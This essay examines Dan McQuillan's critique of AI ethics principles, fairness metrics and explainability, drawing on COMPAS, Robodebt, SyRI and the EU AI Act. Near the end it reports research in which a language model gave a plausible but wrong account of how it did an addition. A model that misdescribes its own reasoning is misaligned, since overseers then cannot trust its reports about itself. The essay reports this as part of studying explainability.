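# Dan McQuillan's critique of AI ethics principles, fairness metrics and explainability

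## McQuillan's argument and the AI ethics it opposes

Dan McQuillan is an academic at Goldsmiths, University of London, who writes about the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). In his main work, the book *Resisting AI* (2022), he argues that people should resist the introduction of AI. Many people in AI ethics think instead that AI does harm when engineers or institutions handle it badly, and that better principles, tests and explanations will reduce the harm. McQuillan thinks these remedies miss most of the harm and help AI spread.

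Western University's notice for McQuillan's March 2026 talk, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, lists a physics degree from Oxford, a doctorate in experimental particle physics from Imperial College London, and his post as Senior Lecturer in Critical AI. Before academia he was Amnesty International's Director of E-communications, according to openDemocracy's author page. Goldsmiths' staff page also lists digital work in the National Health Service, work with people with learning disabilities and mental health problems, and websites he created with asylum seekers. His examples often involve welfare claimants, psychiatric patients and migrants.

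### How a classifier draws its line

McQuillan bases his case on the arithmetic of machine learning, in which engineers fit a statistical model to examples instead of writing rules by hand. In *People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning* (2018) he explains it with tumours. Suppose a hospital has MRI scans of tumours and knows which ones turned out to be malignant. Each tumour becomes a dot on a chart of size against density, red if malignant and green if benign. The task is to find the line, called the decision boundary, that best separates red from green. A new tumour is then classified by which side of the line its dot falls on.

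In the simplest case the line has the equation w₁ × size + w₂ × density + b = 0, where w₁, w₂ and b are numbers the computer can adjust. The computer starts with arbitrary values, classifies every tumour in the set, compares the results with the real diagnoses and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. It then adjusts w₁, w₂ and b slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. In a 2019 talk, *Towards an anti-fascist AI*, McQuillan compares the process to fitting a straight line through scattered points by least squares. The comparison is loose, because a classifier's loss measures wrong classifications rather than gaps between points and a line, but both procedures turn a question about the world into a search for the lowest value of one quantity.

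The benign and malignant dots overlap, so no line classifies every tumour correctly. Some benign tumours land on the red side (false positives) and some malignant ones on the green side (false negatives). Moving the line to catch more cancers also produces more false alarms. Whoever sets the penalty for each kind of error decides how many false alarms one missed cancer is worth, because the positions of the dots don't determine it.

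Deep learning, the kind of machine learning McQuillan mostly has in mind, applies the same principle to far more adjustable weights, arranged in layers. The computer passes the error back from the last layer to the first, correcting weights as it goes. The layers come to respond to features that, unlike size and density, no engineer chose beforehand. An engineer can read every weight in the finished network, but turning the weights into reasons a person could follow is difficult, and McQuillan calls this difficulty sometimes insurmountable.

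McQuillan concludes that the procedure runs on any numerical data, whether about house prices or terrorism suspects, and that it reproduces any prejudice in the data. A model trained on arrest records, for example, reflects where the police chose to look. He adds that the patterns are correlations, which may have nothing to do with causes, and that predictions encourage people to act before the predicted event happens.

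In the 2019 talk, McQuillan also argues that fitting a model discards conditions that people share, because they have no predictive value. This is mathematically correct when a condition is the same for everyone. If every family in a child-welfare dataset is poor, poverty cannot help distinguish one family from another, so the model will base its risk scores on whatever differs between them. If poverty varies across the dataset, the model can use it, and may well give poor families higher risk scores because of it. In both cases the agency gets a ranking of families rather than a finding about poverty.

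### The remedies

Ethics principles are published lists of values that companies or public bodies say their AI will follow. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid*, McQuillan (2021) cites the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI as an example of attempts to correct AI through ethics. In its 2019 guidelines, the group asks for transparency, human oversight and accountability, among other things.

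A fairness metric is a statistical test of whether a model treats groups equally. One common test compares each group's false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model wrongly flags. A tumour model would fail this test if it raised false alarms for 5 per cent of women with benign tumours and 15 per cent of men with them. The news organisation ProPublica relied on this test when it accused COMPAS, software that scores American defendants for their risk of reoffending, of unfairness to black defendants. Engineers can also try to correct the unfairness a test reveals, for instance by altering the training data to remove stand-ins for race or gender.

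Explainability methods try to show in human terms why a model gave a particular output. For example, a method might identify "urgent" and "money transfer" as the words that led a spam filter to flag an email. McQuillan discusses this case in the 2018 article and calls that kind of account a rationalisation after the event. He says the words make sense to a reader, but the filter only minimised a function over a whole collection of emails.

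In the book, his list of weak remedies also includes legal regulation and human-in-the-loop rules, which require a person to review or approve an automated decision.

### AI as an apparatus

These remedies mostly act on the model, or on the people who build and run it. McQuillan uses "AI" to mean something larger. In the introduction to *Resisting AI*, he includes the institutions that a model needs before it can affect anybody, and those institutions' assumptions about how to divide and value people. He calls this "layered and interdependent arrangement of technology, institutions and ideology" an apparatus. (In 2018 he had defined an apparatus as tools, protocols and institutions; he added ideology later.) A hospital might use the tumour classifier to call patients in for a second scan, and an insurer might use it to refuse them cover. The line on the chart would be the same in both cases,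 but under McQuillan's definition these would be two different apparatuses.

This definition lets McQuillan include cases that involve no machine learning, which he openly calls precursor systems, and extend his argument to any future use of statistical optimisation as an answer to social problems. His critique would therefore still apply if deep learning fell out of use. But the definition also makes it hard to tell how much of a given harm comes from the optimisation and how much from an agency that would have been just as harsh with paper forms.

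McQuillan answers that the two reinforce each other, and he calls the fit between them "resonance". In *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan*, Andrus and tang, two researchers who reviewed the book sympathetically, relate the idea to the political theorist Langdon Winner's view that some technologies need particular social arrangements to function, as a nuclear plant needs central administration. On their reading, McQuillan goes further and argues that AI also gives institutions a way of seeing people as deserving or undeserving, risky or safe, which suits an agency short of money. This plausibly explains why institutions buy such systems, but only particular cases can show whether the systems then make things worse.

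### Three claims in one

McQuillan tends to run his objections to the remedies together. They come apart into three claims:

1. The remedies do little to reduce the harms of AI (inadequacy).
2. The remedies make AI look acceptable, and leave the practice they make acceptable as it was (legitimation).
3. The harms come from the way society arranges its institutions and resources, and not from a faulty model or a bad actor (structural harm).

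None of these implies either of the others. An explanation tool can fail simply because its designers built it badly, which is not evidence of anything about social structure. It can also fail in an internal test that nobody outside the company hears about, and so reassure no one.

Legitimation can occur even when the remedy works. For example, an audit might halve the false positive rate of a model for detecting benefit fraud, and ministers might then cite the audit when they extend the model to ten more benefits. The audit would have improved what it measured, but it would also have won acceptance for the rest of the programme, including its unchanged treatment of people under suspicion. Legitimation can also occur when the harm is not structural, as when a company publishes principles to calm the public about an ordinary software fault.

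The structural claim looks the likeliest to carry the others with it, and I think McQuillan often relies on that appearance.

In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* (2022), an essay adapted from the book, McQuillan mentions mouldy housing as a cause of asthma. Inhalers relieve that asthma without repairing the housing. A remedy that leaves the causes of a harm in place may still spare some people the harm, and we need evidence to know how many. To conclude from structural harm that a remedy aimed at the model is inadequate, McQuillan needs the further premise that such a remedy cannot reduce a harm whose cause lies outside the model. The asthma case shows that this kind of premise does not hold in general. Structural harm also does not show that ethics statements provide legitimation, because the harm could continue even if the statements convinced nobody.

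Some people inside AI ethics share part of McQuillan's position. Mühlhoff (2025) argues that work on bias and fairness can backfire as "bug-fixing services to the industry" unless it confronts the link between automated injustice and profit. He thus accepts much of what McQuillan says about legitimation and structure, but he concludes that AI ethics should pay attention to power, and he still works in the field. Andrus, who spent two and a half years at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, reports that most "ethical AI" work there and elsewhere never asked whether large, unaccountable companies should build sorting tools on this scale. This is one insider's impression, not a survey, but it supports the charge that the field takes the product for granted.

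### Where he makes each claim

In the 2018 article, McQuillan mainly argues that AI ethics is inadequate. He writes that questions of fairness are "unsolvable at the level of the machinic methods themselves" because they require a discussion of values. His tone is still moderate. He accepts that technical fixes may help somewhat, says that machine learning is not inherently bad or dangerous, and hopes to reclaim it through people's councils, assemblies where the people affected could contest automated decisions.

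McQuillan first argues that ethics legitimates AI in *Non-Fascist AI* (2019), where he divides the liberal response to AI into a weak form, which promotes ethics, and a strong form, which compels fairness by law. He dismisses the weak form as "a PR exercise designed to calm public fears" while industry carries on. He objects that the strong form treats society as an even playing field and so hides the inequalities that produce perfectly legal injustices. In the talk of the same year, he is more careful about ethics, claiming only that *most* ethical AI works as public relations. His only source for this is a *New York Times* article, which is thin support for a claim about a whole field.

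In *Non-Fascist AI*, McQuillan also uses "legitimation" in another sense. He predicts that AI will lend authority to the decisions of companies and governments, as bureaucracy did in the twentieth century. This is a separate claim from his charge that ethics legitimates AI, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Chapter 2 of *Resisting AI*, "Collateral Damage", contains McQuillan's fullest combined argument that the proposed remedies are inadequate and that AI causes structural harm. In his own summary, the remedies do little about harms that fall mostly on already marginalised people, and AI passes moral judgement on target groups while obscuring the structural causes of their problems. George (2024), reviewing the book, lists the chapter's cases as COMPAS, the EU's regulation of AI, Britain's Troubled Families Programme and the Netradyne system at Amazon.

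The chapter is in the critical half of the book. Chapter 1 explains how deep learning works and the labour and energy behind it. Chapter 3, "AI Violence", deals with AI's borrowed scientific authority, insecure work, bureaucracy and race. Chapter 4, "Necropolitics", deals with what AI may enable in a time of austerity and crisis. The other three chapters discuss alternatives: feminist and decolonial accounts of knowledge, then workers' and people's councils, then technology for the common good.

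After the book, McQuillan makes the structural claim more strongly. *Deep Learning and Human Disposability* ties it to British austerity, where he argues that ranking and classifying help a state with reduced budgets ration what is left. The abstract of a 2024 University of Essex seminar, *An anti-fascist approach to AI means decomputing*, describes AI as producing "a nested set of inevitable harms". In June 2025 he gave a seminar titled *The role of the University is to resist AI*. An April 2026 preprint, *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, proposes decomputing, a programme of reducing reliance on large-scale computing.

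Calling the harms "inevitable" goes much further than the 2018 position. If they were inevitable, only doing without AI could remove them, and the claim that they are structural would come much closer to entailing that ethics principles, fairness metrics and explainability are inadequate. That claim would also need far stronger evidence than a collection of bad cases, since a single well-documented system that did no such harm would count against it.

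McQuillan often says that AI works badly, but his structural claim does not depend on this. In the 2019 talk he says that people usually object to false positives, but that the deeper problem is imposing one idea of what is for the best, which results in a ranking of people. A more accurate model would produce a more accurate ranking, so better performance would answer some of his complaints about brittleness but not this objection.

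### What he means by "anti-fascist"

In the book, subtitled *An Anti-fascist Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, McQuillan claims that AI "lends itself to 'fascization'", by which he means solutions that tend towards fascism. He states in the introduction that he is not calling AI fascist and sees no deterministic link between the two.

McQuillan takes his definition of fascism from the historian Roger Griffin, who summed it up as "palingenetic ultranationalism", the belief that a nation, understood as an ethnic community, must go through a violent rebirth. McQuillan argues that such ideas gain mass appeal in a crisis that seems too big for ordinary politics, and gain power when an elite decides it needs them to protect its position. AI could contribute by making certain responses to a crisis seem normal, especially those that sort people into "us" and "them" and treat the difference as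 innate. His concern includes democratic governments as well as dictatorships. He thinks an agency that excludes people because of a score they cannot see or challenge has moved some way towards a "state of exception", the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's term for a condition that places people outside the normal protection of law.

McQuillan's earlier wording was looser. In *Non-Fascist AI* he wrote of resisting "fascist AI" and described following automated outputs without reflection as a form of everyday fascist thinking. The book's version is easier to defend but harder to test, because a tendency can exist for years without producing the outcome it tends towards.

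A reader can reject this warning and still accept all three claims about the remedies, none of which involves fascism. But the warning explains McQuillan's impatience with partial improvement. If AI may help bring about authoritarian politics, a lower error rate does little to reassure him, and an anti-fascist approach has to address the conditions that make such politics possible as well as oppose the systems.

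## Ethics principles, law and human oversight

McQuillan dismisses both ethics principles and fairness law, the weak and strong forms of liberal restraint, in a single paragraph of *Non-Fascist AI*. He gives no cases there, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

### Do principles change what developers do?

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, collects much of the evidence that principles don't restrain developers. In one experiment he cites, McNamara and colleagues told some software engineering students and professional developers to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Their decisions did not differ discernibly from those of a control group. Munn adds that the developers did not change their established ways of working. This claim goes beyond the result, because the participants were judging hypothetical situations,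 with no manager or review board to answer to. Munn also cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics mattered, but everyone answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account.

Munn thinks principles fail partly because they are vague. A company can define "well-being" or "sustainability" to suit a product it has already designed, and even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. He also blames workplaces and degree courses that otherwise ignore ethics, and the lack of any penalty for breaking a principle. He calls the whole effort dangerous because it uses up money and expertise that could do more good elsewhere.

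The philosopher Lundgren (2023), in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, accuses Munn of cherry-picking. He points out that some guidelines turn their principles into requirements that a non-specialist can check, and that one set has more than 70 of them. One requirement in that set is that developers balance explainability against performance according to the setting, since accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explanation more in policing. Lundgren also cites a survey in which 73 of 84 guidelines already included calls for transparency, one of Munn's recommendations.

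That count covers what guidelines say, but Munn complained that developers don't follow them. He and Lundgren largely agree on enforcement. Lundgren accepts that guidelines lack enforcement on their own, but says it can come from elsewhere. His example is the CE mark, with which manufacturers certify that their own products meet European standards. But this self-certification is backed by European law, which makes the mark compulsory for many products and lets authorities take wrongly marked goods off sale.

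Neither article discusses McQuillan. Munn's view of ethics principles is close to McQuillan's, but Munn's alternatives to them include audits, better datasets and humans in the loop, which McQuillan would count among the weak remedies.

A company can easily withdraw a promise of this kind, as Google did. In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles. They included a list of applications it would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google deleted the list, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. Two of its executives wrote at the time about a global competition for AI leadership and the need to support national security.

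The list probably limited the work Google pursued while it lasted, though. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. Google could have left the list up if it had no effect on the company's decisions.

### Does ethics win consent?

The legitimation claim needs separate evidence that an ethics programme led lawmakers to refrain from regulating or the public to accept a system.

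The most direct testimony comes from Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) reprints his account. Ochigame argues that technology companies can accept voluntary principles, and moderate laws that require technical adjustments, but oppose laws that restrict or ban a product. Talk of "ethical AI" keeps the discussion on the options they can accept. In 2019, for example, San Francisco and three other cities banned facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a law that would require tests for bias. Washington passed such a law in March 2020, sponsored by a state senator who worked for Microsoft.

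Ochigame also describes an episode at the Partnership on AI, the group that Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that would replace cash bail with algorithmic risk assessment. The Media Lab was a member, and Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose such tools altogether, whereas the draft treated the problem as one that better data could solve. One colleague warned in an email of "the risk of legitimation via these industry-led regulatory efforts". Ito complained to a billionaire investor that "they water down stuff we try to say". The final statement conceded that many experts think a score alone can never justify detention. The lab stayed in the Partnership.

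Ochigame saw these emails and meetings at first hand, and they are good evidence that companies used ethics to steer policy towards mild rules. They are much weaker evidence that this worked. The four city bans passed at the height of the ethics boom. Californian voters rejected the bail law in November 2020, so it never took effect. Google's 2019 external ethics council, which according to Munn had no power to veto a project, failed to reassure critics. Google cancelled it within weeks, after a backlash over one of its members.

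In Europe, ethics principles came before binding law but did not replace it. The EU's High-Level Expert Group published its guidelines in April 2019, and one of its members denounced them as "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". Two years later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and lets regulators fine companies. The guidelines may have delayed the law, but the dates alone don't show whether they did.

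Phan and colleagues argue that the ethics industry keeps growing anyway because companies get a better reputation and universities get money and prestige. This exchange continues as long as the research doesn't threaten the business. They point to Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in its ethical AI team, whose employment there ended in a dispute over a critical paper. They also acknowledge that companies have funded a good deal of high-quality, independent work.

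There is decent evidence that companies hoped ethics would protect them, and that their money shaped what academics studied. McQuillan's claim that ethics calms "public fears" has the least support, because none of this evidence measures what the public believed.

### Injustices that the law permits

McQuillan objects that fairness law assumes a level playing field. Suppose, for example, that a benefits office scores every claimant for fraud and investigates the tenth with the highest scores. It investigates men and women at the same rate, and black and white claimants at the same rate. A court that applies discrimination law may well find nothing wrong. But the office scores only people poor enough to claim benefits, and British equality law, for one, does not treat poverty as a protected characteristic.

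In the 2018 article, McQuillan also worries about due process, because acting on a prediction bypasses the presumption of innocence. He adds that officials may give a calculation more weight than the person's own account, if they ask for that account at all. In *Non-Fascist AI* he writes that such classifications will have "the force of law without being of the law".

That description fits Robodebt well. Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme to recover welfare overpayments from 2015 to 2019. It used no machine learning, so it belongs with what McQuillan calls precursor systems. It averaged a person's annual income from tax records over the year's 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Chapter summaries by Co-liberative Computing place the book's welfare cases from Europe and Australia in Chapter 3.

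Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to owe A$200 for each fortnight on benefits, a false debt of A$2,600 in total.

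She then had to disprove the debt. According to Pursuit's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, people needed payslips from the period in question to contest a debt, which made the debts effectively impossible for many to challenge. Moynihan writes in *Robodebt* that the scheme treated silence as acceptance of the debt and did not explain how it had calculated the amount.

Legal remedies came slowly. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself establish a debt. The government did not lodge an appeal, which would have risked a public precedent, and kept sending notices. In November 2019 it conceded a case that Deanna Amato had brought over her own debt, and the Federal Court declared the debt unlawful. A class action on behalf of about 600,000 people followed. The government settled it for A$112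 million, on top of refunds and cancelled debts, without admitting liability. By then the false debts had contributed to severe mental illness and suicides.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". It referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. The evidence it uncovered helped the claimants reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million.

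Australia's Robodebt scheme supports McQuillan's point that the legal playing field is not level. A claimant without payslips faced a department that could lose in a tribunal and continue the scheme anyway. But the scheme was illegal throughout, so it is a poor example of a "perfectly legal" injustice. Australia's rules were adequate, but for about four years nobody could make the government obey them.

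The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) is a better test, because parliament had authorised it by statute. SyRI combined government records, such as those on work, benefits, taxes and debts, to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it in poor neighbourhoods and kept the risk model secret. A coalition of civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges said they could not check how the model worked, and noted the risk of discrimination in using it only in "problem" districts. The state did not appeal.

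SyRI, the subject of the Hague ruling, was separate from the childcare benefits scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, though people often confuse the two. In that scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and one of its own risk models treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

The SyRI ruling counts against McQuillan's critique, since the court struck down a practice that had been legal until then, on grounds much wider than unequal error rates. But the victory was limited, because the court accepted fraud detection as a legitimate aim, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader data-sharing law that critics call "Super SyRI".

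Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), one of McQuillan's more sympathetic readers, also thinks McQuillan gives up on law too quickly. In his review of the book in the *International Journal of Communication*, he "could not agree more" with McQuillan's remark in Chapter 2 that AI often exposes "the comprehensive failure of the law to address real injustice". But he defends the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the Austrian privacy group noyb ("none of your business"), which brings cases under it. Meta had not launched its social network Threads in the EU when he wrote the review, and he attributed this largely to fear of noyb's lawsuits. He argues that such collective litigation is one of the tactics that McQuillan's own ethics of care calls for.

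The example is less convincing now, because Threads opened in the EU in December 2023, about five months after its American launch. Similarly, in June 2024, noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta went ahead in 2025, with an option for users to object. Litigation led to delays and some concessions in these cases, which is more than McQuillan allows for but much less than control. SyRI is the stronger example for Cabello Fernández-Delgado's argument.

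### The reviewer inside the institution

Many laws and guidelines also require a human in the loop. In the 2019 talk, McQuillan says this won't help, because "that human will be subsumed by the self-interested institution-in-the-loop". The reviewer of a risk score works for the agency that bought the software, usually because it was short of money. Overruling the score takes longer than agreeing with it and is more likely to bring blame if the case goes wrong. McQuillan also expects automated judgements to make staff thoughtless in the philosopher Hannah Arendt's sense, unable to criticise their instructions or reflect on the consequences. According to Co-liberative Computing's summary of chapter 2 of the book, he adds that when such a system fails, the human often gets the blame instead of the system.

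Robodebt fits only part of this. The government had largely removed the human check, since officers no longer had to ask employers for payroll details before a debt went out. But plenty of people inside the institution did think. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was probably unlawful. In 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned the head of the department that it was raising false debts. They saw what was wrong but had no power to stop it, so "overruled" describes them better than "subsumed".

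Adding more reviewers is pointless if staff lose the ability to judge. But if they can judge and their managers ignore them, it might help to have a reviewer who has the authority to halt a decision and some protection from the employer.

The EU's AI Act goes some way towards this. It requires that systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, be overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers must be able to override the output and must know about the tendency to over-trust it. But the agency that uses the system still chooses and employs them, so McQuillan's objection mostly still applies.

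These duties are also among the last parts of the Act to take effect. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans, including one on some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those in welfare, were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. As adopted, the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, so it would probably not cover Robodebt, which divided a number by 26.

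## Fairness metrics and explainability

McQuillan's main example of the limits of fairness metrics is COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk from one to ten. A judge may see the score when deciding whether to release someone before trial. In 2016, ProPublica used the scores of 7,214 defendants in Florida to argue that COMPAS was unfair to black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, replied that it was fair.

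McQuillan quotes both sides' numbers in his article on people's councils. Northpointe pointed out that a score of seven meant the same for everyone, because 60 per cent of white defendants and 61 per cent of black defendants with that score reoffended. ProPublica looked instead at the defendants who did not reoffend, and found that the software had rated 42 per cent of the black defendants and 22 per cent of the white defendants as medium or high risk.

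Northpointe and ProPublica both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. Northpointe measured how likely a defendant with a given score, such as a seven, is to reoffend, which is what a judge wants to know. ProPublica measured the chance that someone who won't reoffend gets a bad score anyway, which matters more to a defendant who is going to stay out of trouble.

### Why a model cannot pass both tests

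The conflict comes from the base rates, the shares of each group who reoffend. In ProPublica's data, the police arrested about 51 per cent of the black defendants again within two years, and about 39 per cent of the white ones. Four quantities are enough to show the problem:

- p is the base rate.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the model flags.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
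- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flags.

In a group of N people, p × N reoffend, and the model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1−PPV)/PPV, so multiplying by that ratio gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1−p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

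Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 25 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

In both groups, 60 per cent of flags are correct, but a person who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. An engineer could equalise these rates by wrongly flagging 300 people in group B instead of 100, but then only a third of group B's flags would be correct. Alternatively, the engineer could reduce the share of group A's non-reoffenders who are flagged to 13.3 per cent and keep 60 per cent of the group's flags correct, but the model would then flag only 100 of its 500 reoffenders.

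The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, if the model never flags anyone wrongly, or if it flags nobody at all. (Northpointe's figures concern a single score, while this identity concerns everyone above a cut-off. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in 2017.)

### What the result proves

McQuillan concludes that better methods cannot settle what is fair, and that people need to discuss values in people's councils instead. He is right that no calculation can choose between the options above, but calculation does show what the options are and how many people each would harm. The COMPAS dispute that McQuillan cites depended on ProPublica's metric.

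Some practitioners agree with him that choices are needed. In *Fair Enough?* (2023), Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues from the data science department of an Italian bank call the demand for fair algorithms nearly meaningless until society decides, among other things, which groups to protect and how to divide them. For example, a lender might treat people under 30 no worse than people over 60 and still treat those aged 20 to 25 badly.

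Regoli and colleagues also recall an earlier debate about how to measure fairness. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers devised several statistical measures of fairness for school and employment tests. By the mid-1970s they knew that the measures conflicted, and by the end of the decade the work had mostly stopped, probably in part because nobody agreed on the underlying ethical and legal standards. Regoli and colleagues want to settle those standards this time rather than abandon the measures.

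### Arrest records and debiasing

McQuillan has a stronger argument about where the base rates come from. "Reoffended" in the COMPAS data means the police arrested the person again, and he links the higher rate for black defendants to heavier policing of black neighbourhoods.

Suppose that 500 people in each group in the table above really reoffend, but that the police catch all of them in group A and only half in group B. The records would show the base rates in the table, 50 and 25 per cent. An auditor working from those records would count the 250 uncaught reoffenders in group B as people who did not reoffend. To detect the mistake, the auditor would need another source, such as a survey that asks people about crimes they have committed or suffered. So a fairness metric can be badly wrong when it relies on the same records as the model, but better measurement could expose the error.

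In his 2019 talk, McQuillan says that debiasing datasets, for instance by removing stand-ins for race or gender, "leaves the core of AI untouched".

He gives a more specific reason in *Data Science as Machinic Neoplatonism*, another 2018 article. A model may settle on a combination of features that disadvantages a group nobody has named, possibly without anyone noticing. This is a weakness of fairness metrics, because an auditor has to choose which groups to compare. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 possible groups, and a dataset the size of ProPublica's would have about seven people in each on average.

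Still, a correction that leaves the core of AI untouched can help many people. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) cites a study of software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted how much a patient would cost, and the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones. In simulations, correcting the disparity nearly tripled the number of black patients who would get extra care. According to Co-liberative Computing, chapter 2 of McQuillan's book also discusses bias from using insurance claims to predict health risk. The case supports his account of how prejudice gets into data, but it also shows that auditors can find the prejudice and engineers can remove much of it.

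### A model with no false positives

McQuillan's objection to ranking people as deserving or undeserving would apply even to a perfectly accurate model.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses a similar thought experiment in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He asks whether COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial gap. The state would still be locking people up for what they might do. Some legal scholars object to locking anyone up on that basis, because it fails to treat people as responsible for their own choices. A metric that compares black and white defendants cannot detect an injustice done to both.

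This is McQuillan's best argument against relying on fairness metrics, but it applies only to some uses of AI. Ranking tumours accurately does not wrong a patient, and McQuillan says in the neoplatonism article that carefully designed tools for clinical decisions "can add a lot of value". The objection must be to what an institution does with the ranking, such as detaining people or cutting off their benefits.

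### Mathematical order and the missing middle

In the neoplatonism article, McQuillan also tries to explain why institutions keep adopting these systems despite disappointing results. Neoplatonists believed that a perfect mathematical order lies behind the imperfect world of the senses. McQuillan's example is Copernicus, who preferred his simple early model of the planets because he thought it mathematically harmonious, even though it predicted their positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred system. McQuillan thinks data science has a similar appeal. Its predictions seem to reveal something deeper than the testimony of the people they concern, so people keep trusting them despite a few known errors.

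One of McQuillan's examples is a Chicago police spokesperson who defended a list of likely offenders by saying that an algorithm could not be racist. But McQuillan offers little evidence that such beliefs matter more than money, and elsewhere he blames austerity.

The article also overstates the effect of the S-shaped function that many classifiers use to turn a weighted sum into a probability. McQuillan says that it pushes the vast majority of cases to nearly zero or one, but whether it does depends on the data. A weighted sum of 0.4 gives a probability of about 60 per cent, roughly the risk that went with a COMPAS score of seven. An institution removes the middle ground when it sets a cut-off and treats everyone above it alike, which fits his wider argument about institutions. In their 2023 review of *Resisting AI*, Milan Stürmer and Mark Carrigan similarly say that the book lacks the detailed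 technical analysis to support its social claims.

### What an explanation explains

McQuillan's first objection to explainability is that a network's weights are hard to turn into reasons. He contrasts a network with Newton's second law, in which a person can see how force depends on mass and acceleration. In a network that recognises handwritten numerals, the input still looks like a blurred number, but the hidden layer looks like a condensed barcode. People supply a plausible account afterwards, as in his spam filter example. He adds that because the model found correlations and not causes, there is no wider theory to check the account against.

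Many explainability tools work without reading a model's weights. SHAP, one of the most popular, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives the average person a risk score of 20. One woman's arrest record alone would raise the score to 40, her postcode alone would raise it to 30, and both together raise it to 60. If SHAP adds the arrests first, the arrests and the postcode account for 20 points each. If it adds the postcode first, the postcode accounts for 10 and the arrests for 30. SHAP averages the two orders and reports 25 points for the arrests and 15 for the postcode.

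These numbers add up to the 40-point rise, but they don't show that the two inputs count for more together than they do separately, or why her postcode matters. They can still be useful to an auditor who didn't know that the model used postcodes. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) similarly argues that tools like SHAP can help developers check whether a classifier's decisions are morally acceptable.

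In the introduction to *Resisting AI*, McQuillan lists lack of explainability among the weaknesses that chapter 2 examines. According to Co-liberative Computing's summary, he argues there that technical fixes leave decisions opaque, which makes errors hard to detect. In a review of the book, George quotes "post-hoc guesswork" from the chapter and applies it to AI in general. The phrase closely matches what McQuillan said about explanations in 2018, but it would be an odd way to describe a model that predicts events before they happen.

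Later research supports him in part. In March 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of the internal steps of one of its language models, and checked their account by switching parts of the model off. When the model added 36 and 59, one part estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This explanation was plausible but wrong, much as McQuillan would expect. However, the researchers did find the real steps, so the obstacle can sometimes be overcome. They said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In August 2025 Narayanan still counted explanations that are both faithful and understandable among the problems that need more research.

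### Explanation and the power to contest

Even a perfect explanation would give the woman in the SHAP example limited help. She could use it to point out an error, such as an arrest record that belongs to someone else. But if her complaint is that her correctly recorded postcode shouldn't count, she needs somebody with the authority to change the rule and a duty to listen to her.

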